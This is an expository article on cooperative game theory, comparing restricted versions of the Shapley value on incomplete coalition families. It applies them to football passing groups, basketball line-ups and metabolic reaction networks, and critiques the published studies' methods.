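The Shapley value treats players equally in all three senses on a complete game. Pintér (2008) notes in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* that symmetry and equal treatment are different axioms but are equivalent for such games. The choice of axiom matters when coalitions are missing.

Suppose the worth of every feasible coalition is the square of its size, and {1,3} is still missing. A single town is worth 1, a neighbouring pair 4 and all three towns 9. A town adds 1 on its own, 3 when it joins one other town and 5 when it joins two, wherever these contributions are defined.

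| Rule | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Feasible-order value | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Myerson value | 8/3 | 11/3 | 8/3 | 9 |

The three towns have interchangeable worths, and any two make equal contributions to the coalitions they share, but under every rule in the table town 2 gets a different payoff from towns 1 and 3. It gets less under the rescaled and feasible-order values because it has no defined contribution of 5, and more under the Myerson value because it connects the other two. The rules satisfy symmetry only in the relabelling sense. Reversing the line swaps towns 1 and 3, which get equal payoffs, but every relabelling that preserves the line leaves town 2 in place.

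More generally, no efficient rule that satisfies the null player axiom can treat players equally in either of the other two senses on this line. Suppose that {2,3} and the full group are worth 20 and all other feasible coalitions are worth 0. Town 1 adds nothing to any coalition, so it must get 0. Towns 1 and 2 are each worth 0 alone, and they can't be compared further because {1,3} is missing, so equal treatment requires town 2 to get the same as town 1. By the same argument, town 3 must get the same as town 2. All three towns then get 0, but efficiency requires their payoffs to sum to 20.

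Equal pay for equal shared contributions is the most demanding of the three, and it can require equal payoffs for players who are known to differ. Take four players in a ring, where players 2 and 4 are both neighbours of 1 and 3. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Players 2 and 4 can both join the empty coalition, {1} or {3}, and they add nothing to any of these, so they must receive the same payoff. But player 4 never adds anything, whereas player 2 adds 1 to {1,3,4}. Swapping the two players can also change a coalition's worth, since {1,2,3} is worth 1 and {1,3,4} is worth 0.

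Hellman and Peretz use the relabelling version, which can apply even where two players cannot be exchanged on their own. On a line of four towns, exchanging only towns 1 and 4 would turn {1,2} into the missing coalition {2,4}. Reversing the whole line also exchanges 2 with 3 and is allowed, so the two end towns must get equal payoffs if the reversal leaves the worths unchanged. Many families allow no relabelling, so Lange and Grabisch consider this form of symmetry ineffective in general and replace it with the condition behind their electrical network.

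### Does rescaling preserve symmetry and marginality?

Cefis and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaled value is not efficient in general, but write that "symmetry and marginality are preserved within the restricted support". The symmetry claim holds only for relabelling. If a relabelling of the players preserves the supports and all the worths, it also preserves the rescaled weights, so the players it exchanges get equal payoffs. Players with interchangeable worths but different supports can get different payoffs, as the size-squared game shows.

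That game uses the stricter kind of support, whereas Cefis and colleagues also use estimated worths. If they estimated {1,3} at 4, in line with the other pairs, each town would get 3 and the problem would seem to disappear, but only because the contributions 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced. If worth is instead the cube of size, the contributions are 1, 7 and 19. Each outer town then gets 9.4 and town 2 gets 9, even with the correct estimate of 8 for {1,3}. The outer towns still lack one of their two contributions of 7, so rescaling gives more weight to 1 and 19.

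For a fixed support, the rescaled payoff satisfies marginality, which requires that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) quotes Young's description of marginality as an independence condition. The rescaled payoff meets this condition because it is a fixed weighted average of the player's own contributions. Any other rule that applies fixed weights to these contributions, including the feasible-order value, also satisfies marginality.

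Under rescaling, a player's weights depend only on that player's own support. If town 3 can no longer act alone in the three-town game, town 1's contributions do not change, and town 1's rescaled payoff remains 3.4. But the order 3, 2, 1 is no longer feasible, so town 1's feasible-order payoff falls from 4 to 10/3. This independence is useful for assessing each player separately. It also explains why rescaling does not preserve efficiency, because one player's weights cannot adjust to the others' to form a flow.

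This independence is not always desirable. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* points out that marginality disconnects a player's payoff from the wider economic environment, which may be hard to accept when the worth of the grand coalition changes dramatically.

On complete games, Young's theorem says that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Pintér illustrates his proof with a three-player game in which single players are worth 0, {1,2} is worth 3, {1,3} is worth 1, {2,3} is worth 2 and all three together are worth 3. To find player 2's payoff, he moves through two other games:

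1. Raise the worth of {1,3} to 2 and that of all three players to 4. Player 2's contributions stay the same, and players 1 and 2 now make equal contributions.
2. Lower the worth of {1,2} to 2 and that of all three players to 3. Player 3's contributions stay the same as in the previous game, and all three players now make equal contributions.

In the last game, symmetry and efficiency give each player 1. By marginality, player 3 also gets 1 in the game before it, which leaves 3 for players 1 and 2, or 1.5 each. By marginality again, player 2 gets its Shapley value of 1.5 in the original game.

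The argument fails when {1,3} is missing. It needs a game in which symmetry makes all three payoffs equal, but relabelling can never force town 2's payoff to equal those of its neighbours. Marginality, efficiency and symmetry therefore no longer determine a unique rule.

### How many rules remain

Hellman and Peretz show that some rule satisfies additivity, relabelling symmetry, the null player axiom and efficiency if and only if a chain of feasible coalitions leads from the empty group to N, with one player joining or leaving at each step. If the rule must also be monotonic, there has to be a feasible order, meaning a chain in which players only join. Requiring linearity instead of additivity doesn't change whether a rule exists or whether it is unique.

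The existence proof follows one chain of coalitions and credits each change in worth to the player who joins or leaves. Averaging the result over all relabellings of the players that preserve the family makes it symmetric without violating the other axioms.

In one of their examples, five players can form only the coalitions that occur along a single chain. Players 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order, player 1 leaves, players 4 and 5 arrive in that order, and player 1 returns. No order is feasible, because neither player 4 nor player 5 can join while players 1, 2 and 3 are all present. Player 1's payoff is

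v({1}) − (v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3})) + (v(N) − v({2,3,4,5}))

Player 1's contribution to {2,3} has a weight of −1, so player 1 gets less when it adds more to that coalition. For example, suppose that {1,2,3}, {2,3,4,5} and the full group are worth 1 and the other coalitions are worth 0. Player 1 then gets −1, players 3 and 5 get 1 each and the others get 0. The four axioms allow no other payoffs on this family, so they are hard to defend as standards of fairness when no order is feasible.

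When feasible orders exist, too many rules usually satisfy the axioms. On the line of three towns, let q be the weight each outer town has for joining nobody. Symmetry and the flow condition then determine the other weights, and the payoffs in the three-town game are 4.5 − 2q for each outer town and 1 + 4q for town 2. Monotonicity limits q to the range from 0 to 1/2.

| q | Orders used | Towns 1 and 3, each | Town 2 |
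|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those that start with town 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 | All feasible orders, equally likely | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | All feasible orders, with Lange and Grabisch's probabilities | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 1/2 | Only those that start at one end | 3.5 | 3 |

The feasible-order value is in the middle of this range, but it depends on treating the orders as equally likely, which does not follow from the axioms. Without monotonicity, q could be any number, and so could town 2's payoff.

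Hellman and Peretz show that this pattern holds whenever each feasible coalition occurs in some feasible order. Exactly one rule then satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and efficiency if and only if every rule that satisfies these axioms is monotonic. If two different sets of weights satisfy the axioms, so does every set on the straight line through them. Far enough along that line, some weight becomes negative, and the rule is no longer monotonic.

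According to the paper's main theorem, only two kinds of connected graph have a unique rule. They are the complete graph, where every player is linked to every other, and the cycle, where the players form a ring. For the complete graph, the rule is the Shapley value.

The proof first shows that a unique rule requires a graph on which relabelling can put any player in any other's place. Otherwise, there are two players x and y such that no relabelling turns x into y. One rule can then use orders that start with x and their relabelled versions, and another can do the same with y. If every non-empty coalition has worth 1, the first player to arrive gets everything, so y gets nothing under the first rule and a positive amount under the second. On the three-town line, one such rule always starts at an end and the other always starts with town 2.

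The second step concerns graphs that pass this test but can be disconnected by removing a connected group. One can choose the group so that exactly two unlinked players, x and y, remain. In the unanimity game of everyone except y, player x completes the coalition by arriving last, or by arriving second to last with y after it. Since relabelling can put any player in any position, x arrives last with probability 1/n. Player x therefore gets exactly 1/n if all the orders used end with two linked players, but more if they include orders that end with x and then y, so the two rules differ. Hellman and Peretz then prove that complete graphs and cycles are the only connected graphs that stay connected whenever a connected group leaves.

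A ring has several symmetric random orders, but they all lead to the same payoffs. In the unanimity game of players 1, 2 and 3 on the four-player ring, player 2 can complete the coalition only by arriving last, because players 1 and 3 can both be present before then only if player 4 connects them. Player 2 therefore gets 1/4, and players 1 and 3 get 3/8 each. The Myerson value gives all three players 1/3, so it differs from the single rule that Shapley's axioms determine on this graph.

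### When only the full group can form

If only the full group is feasible and it has at least two members, players cannot join one at a time, so nobody has a defined marginal contribution. Every player is then vacuously a null player, however much the group produces, and the null player axiom requires every payoff to be 0. Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to v(N), so no rule can satisfy both axioms.

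Dividend sharing still pays everyone, because it does not depend on individual arrivals. The full group has a dividend of v(N), which its members divide equally. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López derive this equal split from fairness in their proof that the R-value is the only fair and component-efficient rule. If the only feasible coalition becomes infeasible, everyone gets 0. Fairness requires its members to lose the same amount, so their payoffs must have been equal.

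One can also change the definition of a null player. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* lets several players join at once if no smaller step is feasible. A player is null only if the worth never changes when that player joins, alone or with others. If only the full group can form and v(N) is not zero, no player is null. The players' weights for the single step from the empty group to N must add up to 1, and relabelling symmetry makes them equal, so each player again gets v(N)/n. In general, efficiency still requires a unit flow, but each arrow carries the combined weight of the players who join together.

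This change does not reconcile the null player axiom with dividend sharing on every family. On the three-town line, both definitions agree because each step between neighbouring feasible coalitions adds one town. If only the full group has a positive worth, town 2 is null but receives a third of the dividend. Aguilera and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions on the family for the approach based on efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom to match the one based on unanimity games.

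### Repairing the total

To make the payoffs of the rescaled value add up to v(N), we can multiply them all by the same factor or give each player an equal share of the shortfall. In the three-town game the shortfall is 1.2, so equal shares add 0.4 to each town's payoff.

| Rule | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled value | 3.4 | 2 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| With proportional scaling | 3.86 | 2.27 | 3.86 | 10 |
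| With an equal top-up | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Feasible-order value | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Proportional scaling preserves relabelling symmetry, and a player who adds nothing still gets nothing. But it violates linearity, because the scaling factor varies from game to game. The three-town game is the sum of a game in which each town contributes a fixed 1 and a game containing only the gains from cooperation, worth 0 for a single town, 2 for a neighbouring pair and 7 for all three. In the first game each town gets 1 and no scaling is needed. In the second, the rescaled payoffs of 2.4, 1 and 2.4 add up to 5.8, and scaling them to 7 gives about 2.90, 1.21 and 2.90. Together the two games give 3.90, 2.21 and 3.90, which differ from the payoffs in the combined game. Scaling therefore also violates covariance, the property that made rescaling preferable to zero filling.

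Marginality fails as well. If town 3 becomes worth 2 alone and all other worths stay the same, town 1's contributions don't change. But the unscaled payoffs now add up to 8.95, so the scaling factor is smaller and town 1's payoff falls from 3.86 to 3.80.

An equal top-up is linear and satisfies covariance, since a fixed sum that a player brings to every coalition raises v(N) and that player's rescaled payoff by the same amount. But it violates the null player axiom. In the game where {2,3} and the full group are worth 20 and every other feasible coalition is worth 0, the rescaled payoffs are 0, 5 and 12. The towns share the remaining 3 equally and get 1, 6 and 13, so town 1 receives 1 although it never adds anything. The top-up also violates marginality, because a linear rule that satisfies marginality must give nothing to a player whose contributions are all zero.

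Equal division enters in a similar way on complete games if one relaxes the null player axiom. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) weakens this axiom and keeps efficiency, linearity and symmetry. The rules that satisfy these conditions are exactly the linear mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division whose coefficients add up to 1. An equal top-up is easier to justify than such a mixture in one respect, because it disappears when every coalition is feasible and leaves the Shapley value unchanged.

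Restoring efficiency while keeping both linearity and the null player axiom requires changing the weights themselves so that they form a unit flow. On the three-town line, town 2 can keep its rescaled weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each outer town's weights must then change from 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to satisfy the flow condition and symmetry. The resulting weights are the feasible-order weights, and the outer towns receive all of the missing 1.2.

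## Estimating a restricted value from data: football players and their passing groups

Football statistics tend to credit the player who shoots, but Cefis and colleagues use the rescaled value to credit everyone who helped build the attack. Unlike in the example of the three towns, the worths are not given, so they had to estimate each one from match records, and most groups of players do not appear in any record.

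### Passing groups as coalitions

The data cover 8,421 actions from the 2022/23 season of Serie A, Italy's top league. An action starts when a player wins the ball from the opponents and ends with a shot. Each action's coalition is the set of players involved in its passes. The average action has 6.5 passes and involves 4.9 players, and one in ten ends in a goal.

One could instead treat the eleven players on the pitch as the coalition. Groups of any other size would then have zero worth, and players who never touched the ball would count as much as those who did.

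Cefis and colleagues count 199,139 possible groups of up to ten among AC Milan's 18 selected outfield players. Only 431 of these groups, about one in 460, took a shot together during the season.

| Players in the group | Possible groups | Observed groups | Share of possible groups observed | Weight for a typical player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 13 | 72% | 69% |
| 2 | 153 | 50 | 33% | 23% |
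| 3 | 816 | 72 | 9% | 6% |
| 4 to 6 | 30,192 | 180 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 7 to 10 | 167,960 | 116 | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The published table lists 6 observed groups of ten players, but its total and percentages imply 8, the number used here. The last column applies the rescaled formula to these counts for a player who shot alone at least once and belongs to an average number of the larger observed groups.

Groups of one to three players make up 0.5% of the possible groups and 31% of the observed ones, but they get 98% of the weight. This measure of cooperation therefore depends mostly on what a player did alone. If a player never shot alone, pairs get 73% of the weight, so a single solo shot can change what the payoff measures.

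### Estimating the worth of a group

The worths come from a model that estimates how likely an action is to end in a goal. Its inputs include the position and angle of the shot, where the first pass was made, the number and average length of the passes, and the number of players involved. Another input is the players' average attacking rating, based on a website that collects opinions from more than 9,000 scouts, coaches and fans. Cefis and colleagues tried a standard regression and XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, and kept XGBoost because it predicted better.

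For each observed group that includes a player, the formula uses the group's worth with and without that player. The worth of an observed group is the sum of the scoring probabilities of all its actions. If the group without the player never took a shot, the model predicts the scoring probability of one fictitious action. This action has the same features as the larger group's action, except for the number of players and their average rating.

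After excluding penalties and players with fewer than 60 actions, Cefis and colleagues had 15 players from Milan and 15 from Napoli, that season's champions. Milan's 505 actions came from 414 groups, and the calculation required fictitious actions for another 1,800 groups. Napoli's 519 actions came from 410 groups, and another 1,834 required fictitious actions. For both teams, more than four fifths of the groups in the calculation never took a shot.

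This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that restricted versions of the Shapley value "simply disregard" unobserved coalitions, in the spirit of Myerson. Cefis and colleagues ignore an unobserved group only when a player would complete it by joining, and Myerson's method gives disconnected coalitions a worth.

The fictitious action keeps the shot's place and angle the same, even if the player removed from the group is the one who took it, so a striker gets no credit in this comparison for reaching a good position. The contribution reflects only the two features that change, and the number of players has almost no effect in the fitted model.

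A player can have a negative contribution merely because scouts and fans rate the player's teammates more highly. Suppose three players rated 90, 84 and 81 take one shot together, and no two of them ever shot as a pair. Their average rating is 85. It would be 82.5 without the first player, 85.5 without the second and 87 without the third. If the model gives better-rated groups a higher chance of scoring, the first player's contribution is positive and the other two players' contributions are negative. The players' effects on the average, 2.5, −0.5 and −2, add up to zero, as they do in any group.

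The formula compares a group with the same group minus one player, not with the average group. Cefis and colleagues nevertheless interpret negative values as a sign that a player's groups produce shots of below-average quality.

### How accurate are the estimated worths?

The model predicts real shots moderately well. Given one action that led to a goal and one that did not, it assigns the higher probability to the goal about 79% of the time. With a threshold suited to the low share of goals, it correctly identifies 79% of goals and 62% of misses, but only 17% of the actions it classifies as goals are goals. Its average squared error is 0.07, compared with about 0.09 for predicting a 10% chance for every action.

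These figures come from 1,000 rounds in which Cefis and colleagues trained the model on a random resample of the actions and tested it on those left out. They could test it only on actions that took place, because nobody knows how often the fictitious actions would have led to goals.

Errors in estimated worths affect the ordinary Shapley value less. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020), which includes an application to basketball, proves that the absolute errors in the players' payoffs add up to no more than the absolute errors in the worths. This is because each worth has little influence on the payoffs. If a group's worth is too high, its members' payoffs rise by a total of the error divided by the number of groups of that size, and everyone else's fall by the same total. With 18 players, there are 48,620 groups of nine, so an error in one such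 group's worth causes changes that together amount to 2/48,620 of the error.

Rescaling removes this protection. Suppose two players each have only one observed group, formed by adding that player to the same unobserved group. An error in the estimated worth of the unobserved group then changes each player's payoff by the full amount of the error, so the total error in the two payoffs is twice as large.

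### Comparing many shots with one

If a group's worth is the sum of the scoring probabilities of its shots, it depends on how many shots the group took as well as how good they were. Suppose players A and B shoot five times as a pair and once together with C, each time with a 10% chance of scoring. The pair's worth is 0.5 and the trio's is 0.1, so C's contribution to the pair is −0.4, even though the shot with C was as good as the others.

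If A and B had never shot as a pair, the model would predict one fictitious shot for them, with a chance of about 10%. C's contribution would then be close to zero. If the trio had also shot five times, C's contribution would be about 0.4, because the formula would compare five real shots with one fictitious shot.

Milan's 414 groups account for 505 actions, so at least 323 groups took exactly one shot. But small groups are probably the most likely to recur, and they have most of the weight.

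The sums are more like dividends than worths. Each action belongs to exactly one group, so the trio's 0.1 does not include what A and B produced as a pair, and the sums for all groups add up to the team's total. If we treat the sums as dividends and split each one equally among the group's members, A and B each get 17/60 and C gets 1/30. These payoffs add up to 0.6, the total for the six shots, and we don't need fictitious actions to calculate them.

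An existing measure, xGChain, works in much the same way. Cefis and colleagues describe it as dividing the value of each shot equally among the players involved. They object that it may overrate players who take part in long attacks, because it ignores the quality of each player's contribution. This is a reasonable objection to equal shares, but they judge that quality largely by comparing groups that differ in number of shots or average rating.

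### Dividing by the standard error

Cefis and colleagues publish each payoff divided by its bootstrap standard error, a ratio they call the PRSV statistic, rather than the payoff itself. The standard error measures how much the payoff varies when they repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The following table gives the statistic for a selection of the 30 players.

| Player | Team | Position | Actions | PRSV statistic |
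|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osimhen | Napoli | Forward | 192 | 4.84 |
| Giroud | Milan | Forward | 142 | 3.81 |
| Leão | Milan | Forward | 201 | 3.44 |
| Tomori | Milan | Defender | 151 | 2.95 |
| Kvaratskhelia | Napoli | Forward | 216 | 1.53 |
| Hernández | Milan | Defender | 202 | −0.29 |
| Di Lorenzo | Napoli | Defender | 239 | −2.25 |
| Rrahmani | Napoli | Defender | 155 | −3.62 |
| Messias | Milan | Forward | 97 | −4.39 |

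Osimhen has the highest statistic and was the league's top scorer, with 26 goals. Tomori's high value suggests that the measure does not simply favour forwards. Cefis and colleagues also say that Hernández ranks relatively high, although his statistic is slightly negative.

Dividing each payoff by its standard error makes the ranking depend on how precise the estimate is as well as how large it is. A payoff of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 gives a statistic of 4, while a payoff of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 gives 2, so the player with the smaller payoff ranks higher. More data usually make an estimate more precise, so a player's statistic can grow even if the payoff stays the same.

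The reason to divide each payoff by its standard error is that players take part in different numbers and kinds of actions, so some payoffs are much less certain than others. The resulting ratio combines the size of contributions with their stability, although Cefis and colleagues say that it separates them. The results table doesn't list the payoffs or the standard errors separately.

The statistic is better suited to testing whether a player's payoff differs from zero. It cannot be used to test whether Giroud contributes more than Leão, because that would require the standard error of the difference between their payoffs. A payoff with a small standard error can still be biased if the comparison of several shots with one distorts it in the same direction in every resample.

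The statistics also cannot be added up to describe a team. The rescaled value is not efficient, so even before the division the payoffs need not add up to the team's expected goals. After the division, each player's figure is in a different unit. The statistics of the 15 Milan players add up to 1.0 and those of the Napoli players to −3.3, although Napoli won the league and Milan finished fourth.

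### What the measure is meant to show

Cefis and colleagues compare the players' ranks with their ranks on xGChain per action. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.38 for Milan and 0.42 for Napoli. They conclude that the two measures capture related but different aspects of attacking play. But with only 15 players per team, unrelated measures would produce correlations at least this strong about 16% of the time for Milan and 12% for Napoli. A low correlation can also mean that one of the measures is noisy.

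The analysis also combines the PRSV statistic with a measure of finishing, the number of goals scored beyond what the quality of a player's shots would predict. Leão does well on both. Messias and Bennacer finish well but have very low PRSV statistics, while Giroud, De Ketelaere, Díaz and Tomori have high ones but score fewer goals than expected.

Cefis and colleagues propose the method as an aid to scouting, for example to find players who contribute more to the team than traditional statistics indicate. The two main limits they name are that the data leave out attacks without a shot and that passing records do not include what players do without the ball, such as runs that draw defenders away. They suggest adding data on players' movements and covering more seasons and competitions.

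The first limit can make players who attempt difficult passes look better than they are. Their passes may usually lose the ball but occasionally create an excellent chance, and the data include them only when the attack leads to a shot.

### Coaches choose which groups play

More seasons of data would make the estimates more precise, but the observed groups would still not be a random sample. Cefis and colleagues point out that coaches choose players based on roles, tactics and how well the players complement one another. Suppose a winger plays well with one forward and badly with another, and the coach never uses the second pair. The winger's average then includes only the good partnership, however many matches we observe.

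They therefore call the result a "context-dependent contribution measure". That dependence is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a player did in last season's team, but it is a problem for scouting, because signing the player changes the context. For example, the winger's new coach may have only forwards of the second kind.

The rescaled weights come from an imagined random order of arrival and don't reflect how often the coach or the players chose each group. A group that shot once has the same weight as a group of the same size that shot ten times. The number of shots affects only the sums that make up the groups' worths.

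### Line-ups that never played

In 2015 Hiller, on his own and with Auer, applied the Shapley value to football teams. Cefis and colleagues write that these studies consider only full teams and base a coalition's worth only on match results. A line-up that never played has no results to add, so these studies in effect give it a worth of zero.

If only elevens can have a worth, a player's Shapley value is 1/n times the difference between the average worth of all possible elevens with the player and the average worth of those without. A squad of 18 has 31,824 possible elevens, nearly all of which never play. Zero filling sets the worth of these unplayed elevens to zero. A player's payoff then depends on the total worth of the line-ups the player appeared in, so someone used in many moderately successful line-ups can rank above someone used in a few very successful ones.

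In *Measuring players' importance in basketball using the generalized Shapley value*, Metulini and Gnecco (2022) instead drop the missing line-ups. They used 21,735 NBA games to estimate how shooting, turnovers, rebounds and free throws affect a team's chance of winning. They then applied the same model to the statistics of each five-player line-up of the Utah Jazz in 2020/21, and took the resulting chance of winning as the line-up's worth.

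In Metulini and Gnecco's model, players arrive in random order and the fifth to arrive completes the line-up. In an ordinary coalition game, a sixth player would reduce the worth to zero because six cannot play. Metulini and Gnecco avoid this by letting the worth depend on the order of arrival, so that anyone who arrives after the first five adds nothing. Each of the n players is fifth with probability 1/n, so a player's payoff is 1/n times the average worth of all line-ups that include the player.

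They estimate this average from the observed line-ups alone, treating them as random draws from all possible line-ups even though the coach picked them. Eleven players can form 462 line-ups (misprinted as 426 in the paper). The analysis uses the 107 that played for more than four minutes in total, which account for 86% of the team's playing time.

Mike Conley has the highest payoff, 0.0504, meaning that his 49 line-ups averaged about a 55% chance of winning. Trent Forrest has the lowest, 0.0002, but this was estimated from a single line-up. Metulini and Gnecco warn that a reliable estimate needs many different line-ups that include the player, and that the method cannot yet rate players in a single game.

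Dropping line-ups makes the payoffs inefficient here too. With all 462 line-ups, the payoffs would add up to the average worth of a line-up. The published payoffs add up to 0.39, while the average worth of the 107 observed line-ups, calculated from the same table, is about 0.48. The sum is lower because it weights every player's average equally, even though Forrest appears in one line-up and Royce O'Neale in 78.

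Metulini and Gnecco also use their values to suggest line-ups to the coach. They fix one player, add the teammate with the highest value in line-ups that include that player, and repeat until they have five. Starting with Rudy Gobert, they add Donovan Mitchell, Conley, Joe Ingles and O'Neale. At the last step, O'Neale is the only remaining player observed in a line-up with the other four, so the method cannot compare him with anyone else. It can recommend only line-ups the coach has already tried.

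The basketball method has one advantage over the football study. It compares chances of winning between line-ups of the same size, so it doesn't require estimating how four players would do without a fifth or comparing several shots with one.

### Reactions in a living cell

The support need not depend on past choices. In *Structural Control of Metabolic Flux*, Sajitz-Hermstein and Nikoloski (2013) use functional centrality, a method they introduced in 2012, to study the chemical reactions in a cell. The reactions are the players. The worth of a set of reactions is the greatest amount of some product, such as the energy carrier ATP, that the cell could make if only those reactions were active. They calculate this by optimising a model of the network, so they can find the worth of any set without observing it.

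A set of reactions is feasible if it can make some of the product. *Functional centrality as a predictor of shifts in metabolic flux states* describes the value in terms of chains that lead from the empty set to the whole network only through feasible sets. These chains resemble feasible orders, except that several reactions can join at once, as they must if the product requires two reactions in sequence.

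Sajitz-Hermstein and Nikoloski require the value to satisfy efficiency, a form of marginality, and symmetry within the restricted family. The payoffs therefore divide the network's full capacity among the reactions, which lets the two researchers interpret each payoff as a "share of control". The football statistics cannot be interpreted this way.

The main difficulty is the number of feasible sets. For larger networks, the method estimates the value from random samples, but it must first list all the minimal pathways that can make the product. Listing them is too slow for a model of all the reactions in an organism.

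Sajitz-Hermstein and Nikoloski tested the method on the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* by switching off several reactions at a time in a simulation. Functional centrality was better than the other structural measures they tried at identifying the reactions with the most influence on production. A similar test in football could check whether a team's attacks suffer most when injuries or suspensions remove the players with the highest values, since the coach doesn't choose those absences.
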